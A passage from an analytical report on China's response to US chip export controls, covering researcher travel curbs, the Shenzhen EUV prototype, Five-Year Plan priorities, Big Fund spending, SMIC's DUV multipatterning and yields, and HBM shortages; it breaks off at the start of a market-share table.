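Beijing has made it harder for its own specialists to travel abroad, even as it has eased entry for foreigners. In March 2025 officials advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for foreign travel. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. That September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips.

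These reports all rely on unnamed sources, but one set of travel restrictions is public. Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on technology imports and exports or endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and change them easily.

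The limits may keep know-how in China, but they also make returning to China riskier. In 2023 a Reuters source said the safest choice for a Chinese scientist was "one foot in China, one foot out". An engineer who now takes a senior post in China may have to give up that option, possibly for the whole family. Bloomberg suggested the policy could lead ambitious people to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

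### How Chinese factories lost their American engineers

US controls restrict people as well as equipment. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the support that "US persons" can give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and everyone physically in the United States.

The rule mattered because chip factories depend on toolmakers' engineers, who often work on site, to keep their machines running. The machines drift out of adjustment and their parts wear out. When the rule took effect on 12 October, American toolmakers pulled their support staff from nearly all the Chinese foundries they served, including YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022). ASML told its American staff to stop certain services to advanced Chinese factories, eeNews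 Europe reported.

Chinese companies also lost some of their own staff. Fortune (2022) reported that hundreds of executives and specialists in the industry held American citizenship, and many had trained in the United States before returning. Semiconductor Digest described a wave of resignations at YMTC, CXMT and other companies. According to Fudzilla, YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who holds an American passport, had stepped down just before Washington announced the rule.

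The effect weakened over time. The US government soon clarified that the rule did not cover administrative or clerical work, as TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* explains. In October 2023 it exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, although American toolmaking companies still need licences. An American at ASML could therefore service machines in China again where Dutch rules allowed it, but an American at SMIC still needed a licence for the same work.

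Chinese factories filled the gaps left by American staff with their own engineers and with foreign suppliers' non-American employees. Some Americans gave up their citizenship to keep working in China. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. Chinese toolmakers also gained an advantage because the US government could not withdraw their service engineers.

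No public figures measure how much production China lost when the American engineers left. China's chip output fell by a record amount in August 2022, two months before the rule took effect, though TechSpot cited the drop as a sign that the restrictions were working. SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei by the summer of 2023, so the departures did not stop its most advanced work, but they probably made it slower and more expensive.

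### The project in Shenzhen

Building a machine that China has never been allowed to buy is far harder than learning to maintain a foreign one already in the factory. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The account relies mainly on two unnamed people, and Chinese authorities did not comment.

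The government runs the project as part of a semiconductor strategy. According to state media, Ding Xuexiang directs that strategy as head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Staff on Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week.

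Former ASML engineers made the prototype possible, the two people said. The project sought out Chinese-born specialists who had recently retired, because they knew ASML's technology but had fewer professional ties to lose. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Chinese citizens who worked for ASML in the Netherlands fall outside the US-persons rule, so Washington had no simple way to block their hiring. Their confidentiality agreements still apply, but ASML finds them hard to enforce abroad.

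The lithography project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hide the final buyer. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them while a camera films each desk. Anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus.

By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled almost an entire factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

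### Why light is only the beginning

An EUV machine makes light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

The mirrors are a major weakness of the Chinese prototype. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each only a few nanometres thick, on a surface that must be smooth almost to the width of an atom. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% would remain after about ten reflections, including the one off the mask. Germany's Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and Reuters' sources said researchers had struggled to obtain anything comparable. An institute in Changchun managed to guide EUV light through the prototype's optics, but they still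 need a great deal of refinement. The institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

Weak EUV light slows chip production. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. The company said the source contained 90% Chinese parts and was three to five years from mass production. Asia Times reports about 100 watts for another Chinese effort and nearly 600 for ASML. These figures may not be strictly comparable, since developers can measure the light at different points.

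ASML's standard machine prints about 220 wafers an hour. If output fell in proportion to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would print five or six an hour. An advanced chip may need 20 EUV layers, so the machine could complete six or seven wafers a day. That would be far too few for a phone maker, but the state might accept it for AI accelerators. About 60 very large chips fit on a wafer, so if half of them worked, a machine running continuously would make about 70,000 working chips a year. Everything else in the process would also have to work.

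Masks are one such problem. An EUV mask is a mirror, and a tiny flaw beneath its surface can appear in every chip it prints. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply most of the blank masks. The light-sensitive coating, or resist, also comes mainly from Japan. Resists print less reliably under EUV light because each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a DUV machine. The same amount of energy therefore arrives in far fewer photons, and by chance some spots receive too few to print properly. DIGITIMES reported in January 2026 that China was speeding up work on domestic resists to reduce its reliance on Japan.

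Errors also accumulate across layers. The machine must place each layer within a nanometre or two of the one below. If each of 20 layers came out right on 99% of chips, 82% of chips would have all 20 right. At 95% per layer, only 36% would. A laboratory can make many attempts to print one good pattern, but a factory must print it thousands of times a day while keeping tin debris off the mirrors.

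### A crash program, and the case against it

Of all the parts of Beijing's response, the EUV project looks most like a crash program. It has a fixed goal, a target date and a chain of command that reaches a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The secrecy and working conditions suggest that speed matters more than cost. People who know the project compared it to the Manhattan Project.

The project's origins fit the view that being denied technology spurred Beijing, though imperfectly. Reuters calls the prototype the result of a six-year drive, which puts its start in 2019, too early for the October 2022 controls to have caused it. The Dutch let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and Washington put Huawei on the Entity List the same year. But the Changchun institute had already finished a state-funded study of EUV technology in 2017, so the 2019 measures seem to have turned an existing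 research topic into an urgent project.

Sceptics mostly question the schedule. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019. At the same pace, China's 2025 prototype would reach that point in 2043. China should be faster, because it can copy a design that works and hire people who built it. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis who once worked for ASML, said success was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

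Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is more doubtful. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports his view that China could manage a one-off demonstration, but describes mass production this decade as highly unlikely. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn suggests that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed researchers need to show results and attract money. These motives may well explain Langdao Silex's announcement, but they explain the Shenzhen project much less well, because China tried to keep it secret.

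Ahn also said in October that he had yet to hear of anyone using a Chinese DUV machine in mass production. China began producing its first immersion models of these simpler machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Immersion models put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

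The prototype would hardly exist without the hired ASML veterans, but they cannot by themselves reproduce Zeiss's mirrors or Japan's masks and resists, which depend on the experience of whole companies. The DUV machines will give an earlier indication than EUV of whether China can close that gap. If SMIC uses them for regular production within a year or two, with yields close to those of its ASML machines, the 2030 target will look more plausible. For EUV itself, the first evidence would be a working chip, and the next would be a machine that prints wafers in a commercial factory for months at a time.

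## Whether US denial produced a crash program

The EUV project looks much like a crash program, but observers disagree about how much the rest of China's chip and AI policy has changed. In *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, an essay for the London think tank Chatham House, Yu (2025) calls the framework for 2026 to 2030 a clear break from every plan since 1978 because it puts economic security on par with growth. Bruegel writes that the plan "confirms and accelerates" a course China was already on.

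US measures could have changed China's priorities without causing a crash program, so the two claims need separate evidence. The Five-Year Plans are useful for detecting a change in priorities because China wrote them on the same schedule before and after the measures.

### The wording of three Five-Year Plans

The Party's Central Committee proposes the main lines of each plan in the autumn before it starts, and the national legislature adopts the full outline the following March. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match, so officials study the outline for signs of what Beijing will approve and fund.

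The plan for 2016 to 2020 came two years before the ZTE ban. In it, the State Council (2016) gave chips one line in a box on emerging industries and left them out of a list of 15 new science programs and projects for 2030. Beijing was not neglecting chips, because it already had state research projects on them under a science plan from 2006. But it still expected to learn from abroad. It wanted innovation "based on import and assimilation" alongside China's own. A Party strategy from May 2016 treated foreign talent and technology transfer as crucial, according to the introduction to CSET's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*. (CSET is a research center at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.)

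By March 2021, when China's legislature adopted the next five-year plan, the US government had acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC. The new plan made self-reliance in science and technology the "strategic support" for national development (CSET's translation). Its table of frontier research fields had a separate entry for chips, which covered design software, equipment, materials and memory. China depended on foreign suppliers in all four areas.

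The plan for 2026 to 2030 puts chips first among six fields in which Beijing promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". The other five are machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Self-reliance is also one of the plan's main objectives for the first time in at least a decade, Ma reported in *China sets 'technological self-reliance' as a key goal* when the Party published its proposal.

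| | 13th plan, March 2016 | 14th plan, March 2021 | 15th plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US measures by then | Limits on a few supercomputing centers | Bans or licence rules for ZTE, Huawei and SMIC | Countrywide controls on chips, tools and HBM |
| Self-reliance | Own innovation, plus imported technology | "Strategic support" for development | A main objective |
| Chips | One line | An entry among frontier fields | First of six fields for "unconventional measures" |
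| Target for research spending | 2.5% of GDP by 2020 | Growth of more than 7% a year | Growth of more than 7% a year |
| Mentions of AI | Not counted | 6 | 52 |

Some apparent changes between the plans are differences in translation. The "new system of nationwide support" in the 2016 plan, the "new structure for leveraging national capabilities" in the 2021 plan and the "new whole-of-nation system" in the 2026 plan are the same Chinese phrase, which means concentrating the state's resources on a chosen task. Since the phrase was already in the 2016 plan, the idea predates the main US measures. Similarly, "unconventional measures" in the 2026 plan is another translation of the phrase that most English reports quote as "extraordinary measures".

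The largest change in the word counts is for AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, counted mentions of AI for the DigiChina collection. By contrast, Ma found that uses of the word "technology" rose 28%, from 36 in the Party's 2020 proposal to 46 in the 2025 one.

The target for research spending did not change between 2021 and 2026, although spending grew 9.1% in 2025. Beijing could still shift money towards chips within the total, but we might expect a government in a great hurry to target faster growth than it already had.

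### Matching the dates

| Chinese step | US measure shortly before | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020: Xi Jinping calls for "independent, safe, and controllable" supply chains | Huawei joins the Entity List, May 2019 | The pandemic disrupts supply chains |
| October 2020: Party proposal makes self-reliance the "strategic support" | TSMC stops supplying Huawei, September 2020 | Pandemic and tariff war |
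| March 2023: Party creates the Central Science and Technology Commission | Broad chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | Party takes over more state functions; ChatGPT appears |
| October 2025: Party proposal calls for "extraordinary measures" | H20 licence requirement, April 2025, relaxed in July | AI boom; chip subsidies abroad |
| March 2026: legislature adopts the plan | Washington opens the way for H200 sales, January 2026 | AI boom; chip subsidies abroad |

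Each Chinese step except the last followed a new US restriction, but this timing is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the steps. The United States acted against Chinese technology companies every year from 2018 to 2025, so almost any Chinese document from that period would have followed some US measure.

The 2020 steps are the strongest evidence that US denial produced the crash program. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted at the time that the Central Committee's proposal discussed technological self-reliance before national security and military spending. The proposal came two years before ChatGPT, so the AI boom cannot explain it. The pandemic may explain part of Xi's April speech, since governments were then worrying about supply chains.

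The commission's origins are more mixed. It took over strategic planning from the science ministry (The Diplomat, 2023). South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party to take science and tech reins* presented it as a way to break through US containment, and Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* reached a similar conclusion. But the same reorganization also created two Party commissions for finance, according to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, and Xi had been moving decisions from ministries to Party bodies for years. That trend can explain why the Party took control of technology policy, and US denial may explain why it did so five months after the October 2022 controls.

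The two most recent steps came while Washington was relaxing its limits on chip sales. Beijing's language did not soften in response, which suggests that its priorities did not simply follow the severity of US controls. Beijing may have assumed the relief was temporary, or its policy may by then have had enough support at home to continue without new pressure.

### What it would take to credit denial

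We can't attribute the difference between the 2016 and 2026 plans to US denial without knowing what Beijing would have written and spent if American chips and tools had stayed on sale. The closest evidence would be internal drafts and budget requests from before and after each US measure.

Leaders' statements can't replace that evidence. Xi has good reason to present an expensive policy as self-defense, and local officials have good reason to repeat his terms when they apply for money. Officials can also use a slogan to relabel projects already under way.

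The meaning of "extraordinary measures" is unclear. Trivium China's *Beijing vows "extraordinary measures" for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) suggested the ban on H20 imports as an example. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer cites a more official explanation, published alongside the plan in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School. That article's examples of unconventional methods include the American CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act. On this account, Beijing is responding to foreign subsidies as well as foreign controls, and it might have felt pressure to match the subsidies even without the controls.

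Comparing the six priority fields would be more informative, because Washington has restricted them to different degrees. It controls chips heavily and biomanufacturing much less, yet Beijing promises unconventional measures for both. If state spending since 2018 had risen much faster on chips than on biomanufacturing, that would be good evidence that US denial produced a crash program, but Beijing publishes no budget that would allow the comparison.

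Others say the controls changed what companies did. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the controls spurred Huawei and Cambricon to develop more chips. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about suppliers. Both could be right even if the government's priorities changed little, since companies that lose a supplier have to find another.

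### The chip fund as a share of GDP

The Big Fund has grown with each phase, but so has China's economy.

| | Phase I, 2014 | Phase II, 2019 | Phase III, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official GDP that year, trillion yuan | 64.4 | 98.7 | 134.9 |
| Fund's capital as a share of GDP | 0.215% | 0.207% | 0.255% |
| Average yearly investment as a share of the same GDP | 0.059% | Under 0.035% | 0.026–0.051% |

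Phase II, the first fund Beijing set up after the measures against ZTE and Huawei, was slightly smaller relative to GDP than phase I. Phase III is nearly a quarter larger than phase II on this measure, but without the 60 billion yuan it committed to the AI fund, it would equal 0.211% of GDP, almost the same as the earlier phases.

The range for phase III's yearly investment depends on whether the money is invested over five years or ten. Even over five years, phase III would invest a smaller share of GDP each year than phase I, which had almost finished investing when the US banned sales to ZTE. Total investment could still be higher in years when phases II and III overlap.

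These figures are strong evidence against the idea that US denial produced a surge in the national fund. They are weaker evidence about tax relief, local money and pressure on buyers, all of which Beijing expanded after 2018. Denial seems to have raised the priority of chips mainly between 2018 and 2021, and to have changed Beijing's rules and targets more than the size of its main fund.

### Goals and deadlines

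A higher priority is still far from a crash program. A crash program needs a fixed goal, a deadline, central command and precedence over the government's other aims, and it must be pursued with little regard for cost. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo program, which put Americans on the moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that both had a single clear goal.

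China's 2026 plan has no such goal for chips. It calls for better mature and advanced processes, new equipment and materials, faster processors, denser memory, and chips made from gallium oxide and diamond, but sets no numerical target for any of them. In September 2026 Beijing issued a plan for electronics manufacturing that makes chips the top priority for strengthening the industry's foundations. But its 2030 targets concern industrial scale, including revenue, according to People's Daily's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Companies could help meet a revenue target by selling more mature chips, without replacing any advanced foreign chips.

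Beijing published more specific targets before the US measures. Its 2014 guidelines named a process node and a year, and Made in China 2025 set percentages. Officials may have stopped publishing such targets because Washington used them as evidence against China. The EUV project had a 2028 target that became public only through unnamed sources, so there may be other secret targets. The lack of a published goal is therefore only weak evidence against a crash program.

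The plan does show some signs of haste. Beijing intends to launch major science projects for 2035 "ahead of time", but does not name them.

### Who is in command

The US Army managed the Manhattan Project through a single organization under General Leslie Groves. China's closest equivalent is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which chooses national research tasks and major projects. But ministries, provinces, state banks and several fund managers control much of the money.

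The plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches and partners and to distribute research funds. Ben Murphy of CSET writes in the DigiChina collection that Beijing wants to close the gap between state laboratories, which make many of China's discoveries, and the companies that could use those discoveries. This may well be sensible policy, but it moves decisions away from the central authorities.

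Beijing also wants several teams to compete on the same problem. That alone doesn't rule out a crash program. The Manhattan Project developed uranium and plutonium at the same time because nobody knew which would work, but Groves's organization ran both efforts, whereas Chinese teams often have different sponsors.

Some Chinese chip toolmakers are consolidating. *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs* (Liu, 2026) reports that Piotech (Tuojing Technology) was looking to buy another toolmaker, Wuxi Shangji, in June 2026. A few large toolmakers would be easier to coordinate than many small ones, but a merger is still a much looser form of coordination than an order dividing up the work.

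Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in the DigiChina collection that the state makes domestic chips the cheapest choice rather than directing companies to adopt particular ones. This understates official pressure, given reports that regulators told companies to cancel Nvidia orders. His account better describes how Beijing treats chipmakers, which still compete for customers and investors. Central control is strongest over which foreign chips companies may buy.

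### The cost compared with Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, nearly 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. Congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a "blank check" in 1944, knowing little about what they were funding.

Beijing has been more careful with chips. Schaefer notes that none of the documents from the March 2026 legislative session calls for massive new subsidy programs. Xi warned officials against herd behavior in his note on the Party's proposal. According to Sun, the Finance Ministry has proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper than their actual price. A domestic product could then beat an equivalent foreign one while costing up to 25% more. A government with little regard for cost would not set such a limit.

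The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year. China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so the same share would be 560 billion yuan in one year, well over the entire capital of Big Fund III.

| Program | Share of GDP in a year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak (1946) | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak (1966) | 0.4% |
| US energy research, peak (1980) | 0.1% |
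| Big Fund III, if it invests everything in five years | 0.05% |
| Chinese chip support, rough total around 2020 | 0.12% |

The rough total is the OECD's rate of nearly 10% of revenue, applied to the industry's 885 billion yuan of sales in 2020, plus about 34 billion yuan from the Big Fund. It leaves out most local equity investment, but even if that doubled the total, support would still be well below Apollo's peak. The comparison also overstates the Chinese effort, because the Big Fund buys shares it can later sell, whereas NASA could not recover what it spent on Apollo.

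American energy research is a closer parallel than either of the famous programs. It expanded after Arab countries cut off oil exports to the United States in 1973, so it too was a response to denial. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private customers had to want the results. Both are also true of Chinese chip policy. The US government lost interest in its most ambitious energy projects when oil prices fell in the 1980s, but the Chinese government is less likely to lose interest in chips, because renewed American sales could stop again at any time.

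Even with low total spending, an ordinary industrial policy could include a smaller crash program. If the EUV project employed 5,000 people at 2 million yuan each a year, including equipment, it would cost 10 billion yuan a year, or less than 0.01% of GDP. Its actual budget is unknown, but a project to develop one machine could be extremely urgent and still be too small to show up in national spending figures.

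### Rival aims

Beijing's main targets for 2030 suggest that technology competes with many other priorities. The plan has 20 headline indicators, none of which measures chips. Officials are responsible for meeting the eight binding indicators, which cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The three innovation indicators are only "anticipatory", meaning that Beijing expects to reach them largely through the market.

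Yu stresses that China's leaders have limited resources and must also deal with youth unemployment, weak consumption and an ageing population. Bruegel thinks they are willing to accept short-term costs for a long-term advantage. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 partly supports Bruegel's view, since it left AI developers short of chips to protect domestic producers. But Beijing also made exceptions when the shortage became serious, which is hard to reconcile with giving chip self-reliance absolute priority.

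With the clear exception of the EUV project, China's effort on advanced chips therefore falls well short of a crash program. It is a high priority under growing central direction, but it has no known single goal or deadline, and Beijing still weighs its cost against other aims.

### AI Plus and general AI

Chip self-reliance can also conflict with Beijing's aims for AI, depending on which aim comes first. The plan gives far more space to using AI than to building the most capable system. Its AI Plus initiative is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Guidance from August 2025 set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

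AI Plus thus has clearer public deadlines than the chip effort, but it depends on decisions by millions of companies and consumers, and no central authority could make all of them. It mostly needs inference, for which Chinese chips are often good enough, so Beijing can pursue it while keeping out many Nvidia chips.

General AI, a system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, would be a more natural goal for a Manhattan Project, but in the plan Beijing promises only to keep "actively exploring pathways" towards it, in EUCLERA's translation. Schaefer calls this the first explicit reference to general AI in a major national policy document, though the Politburo had already told officials to pay attention to the subject in April 2023. She suggests that Beijing may doubt that current methods are the only route, or may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. Johanna Costigan,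 another contributor to the DigiChina collection, notes that the government's work report for 2026 does not mention general AI, and infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term aim.

In one bolder line of the plan, Beijing says it will build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", listed in a box on brain research. But the same entry also covers brain diseases and neural activity and gives no date or budget, so it is weak evidence of a crash program.

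Spending on AI computing is easier to mistake for a crash program. The NDRC projects that 4 trillion yuan will go into computing networks over five years. That averages 800 billion a year, or nearly 0.6% of GDP, a larger share than the US spent on Apollo at its peak. But most of the money is supposed to come from enterprises, and the networks will serve ordinary business as well as AI research. American companies plan to spend more than 2% of US GDP on AI in 2026 without a government program directing them, so a huge sum is no longer a reliable sign of a crash program.

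A crash program for frontier AI would probably concentrate the best available chips, including imported ones, in a few places. So far Beijing has promised only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and others compete for chips and engineers. An order to build such a cluster, reserve scarce Nvidia chips for it and put rival labs to work on one model would be strong evidence of a crash program.

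## What the spending produced in chips and computing power

Chinese companies now sell about half of the AI accelerators that Chinese data centers buy, but customers wait more than a year for the newest ones. Supporters and critics of the US controls both cite results like these. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says tighter controls are accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, says the controls are why Huawei lags behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency.

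Both claims can be true, and China's progress varies a great deal from one step of production to the next.

| Step | Position in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Chinese suppliers received about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending in 2025 | Lithography and inspection |
| Advanced foundry | SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips | Capacity, yield and power efficiency |
| HBM | CXMT is about to start limited production | Only 20–30% of its chips are usable |
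| Packaging | JCET has developed 2.5D and 3D packaging | Output, and too little HBM to package |
| Accelerators | Huawei shipped 572,000 in six months | Speed per chip |
| Software | Huawei's chips can run major open models | Training the largest models |

The best results are in mature chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese foundries filled their factories, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, largely because Chinese customers bought from them. They remained behind in lithography, high-end measuring tools and the most advanced nodes.

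SMIC's second-quarter revenue rose 36.1% from a year earlier to pass $3 billion for the first time, and its profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Revenue reached $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% coming from China. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited demand for AI-related chips, but the ones he named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). These support accelerators in a server but do not replace them. SMIC does not publish its output of 7-nanometre chips, so its record sales are a poor guide to how many accelerators it can make.

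### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine's finest pattern depends on its light and its lens:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 71 nanometres apart at best, and about 80 in practice. The finest metal lines in TSMC's first 7-nanometre process were 40 nanometres apart.

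SMIC makes up the difference by building one layer in several passes. It can divide a pattern between two masks, print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. If the second pass is slightly out of position, the gaps between lines become uneven and some circuits fail.

Another method is to print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. Two walls of film remain for each line, which halves the spacing, and repeating the process halves it again. The walls are aligned automatically, but they only form regular parallel lines, so SMIC needs further masks to cut them into a circuit. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so the approach was already proven. It gets much harder at later nodes, where TSMC switched to EUV.

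Each extra pass adds etching, coating, cleaning and measuring, and takes up time on scarce foreign machines. A DUV machine that can make 250 exposures an hour finishes a layer on only about 60 wafers an hour if the layer needs four exposures.

The extra passes also add defects, which hurt large chips most. In a simple model, the share of working chips, or yield, is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose a process has 0.08 defects per square centimetre and 30 extra passes add 0.002 each, for a total of 0.14. The yield of a phone chip of one square centimetre falls only from 92% to 87%. For an AI chip of 6.65 square centimetres, it falls from 59% to 39%. The defect rates are invented, but they help explain how SMIC could supply Huawei's phones and still struggle with accelerators.

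The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable production. At the yields in this example, that premium would make each working AI chip a little over twice as expensive.

SMIC's chipmaking is still improving. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process, which is still 7-nanometre-class. SMIC had fitted more transistors into the same area, but the chip was much less power-efficient than foreign rivals. This matters more in a data center than in a phone, because thousands of chips run there all day.

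### From 1,000 wafers to usable accelerators

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator joins two large processor chips, each about 6.65 square centimetres, and surrounds them with eight stacks of HBM. About 80 of these processor chips fit on a wafer. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that Huawei's AI chip yield had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year. The 85% packaging yield used below is an assumption.

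| Stage | Assumption | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Print 1,000 wafers | 80 chips on each | 80,000 chips |
| Test the chips | 40% work | 32,000 chips |
| Pair them | Two for each accelerator | 16,000 pairs |
| Package them with HBM | 85% work | 13,600 accelerators |

At 16-bit precision, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing speed, so 1,000 wafers would provide about 11,000 H100-equivalents. With yields of 60% for the chips and 95% for packaging, the same wafers would provide 22,800 accelerators instead of 13,600. But if Huawei had enough HBM for only 8,000 pairs of processor chips, it would get 6,800 accelerators, no matter how many processor chips SMIC made beyond that.

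Huawei shipped about 95,000 accelerators a month in the first half of 2026, which on these assumptions would require about 7,000 wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity at the end of September was 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*), or about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced factories use. Huawei's accelerators would therefore use less than 2% of SMIC's capacity, so most of SMIC's expansion could have little effect on the supply of AI chips.

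SMIC may not have made the chips in some of the accelerators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend processor chips for Huawei through intermediaries, enough for about a million 910Cs. Huawei's shipments therefore probably overstate what China could make by itself, at least in 2025.

Other Chinese designers need the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes capacity on those lines as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

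### The memory bottleneck

Memory may be an even tighter constraint. In late October, CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, within two months. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that about 20–30% of CXMT's chips meet specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

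In the example above, 16,000 pairs of processor chips need 128,000 HBM stacks. If the reported yields apply to finished stacks, CXMT would have to start about 512,000 stacks to produce that many at a 25% yield, while SK Hynix would have to start about 183,000.

CXMT also has a strong commercial reason to make conventional memory instead of HBM. It held 10% of the world market for conventional memory by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.71 billion yuan, more than seven times that of a year earlier, as a worldwide shortage raised prices. With every production line it moves to HBM, CXMT gives up some of those sales for a product that mostly fails inspection. Its decision to go ahead suggests that customers are desperate, that the state is pressing it, or that it expects yields to improve quickly.

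No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei ships its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Chinese. Chinese chipmakers also buy foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price.

CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and the US did not restrict HBM sales to China until December of that year. The ban cannot have prompted the project unless CXMT anticipated it. But the resulting shortage is a likely reason CXMT is starting production at such low yields.

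Packaging is less of a weakness, though it can't make up for missing HBM. Tao reports that JCET has developed packaging that places chips side by side on a shared base (2.5D) or stacks them (3D). The broker Orient Securities, cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally*, says limited access to advanced nodes is spurring innovation in packaging because packaging can improve overall performance.

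### Who supplies the Chinese market

Nvidia's market share has fallen quickly, though the figures come from sources with different methods.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Chinese companies' share | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
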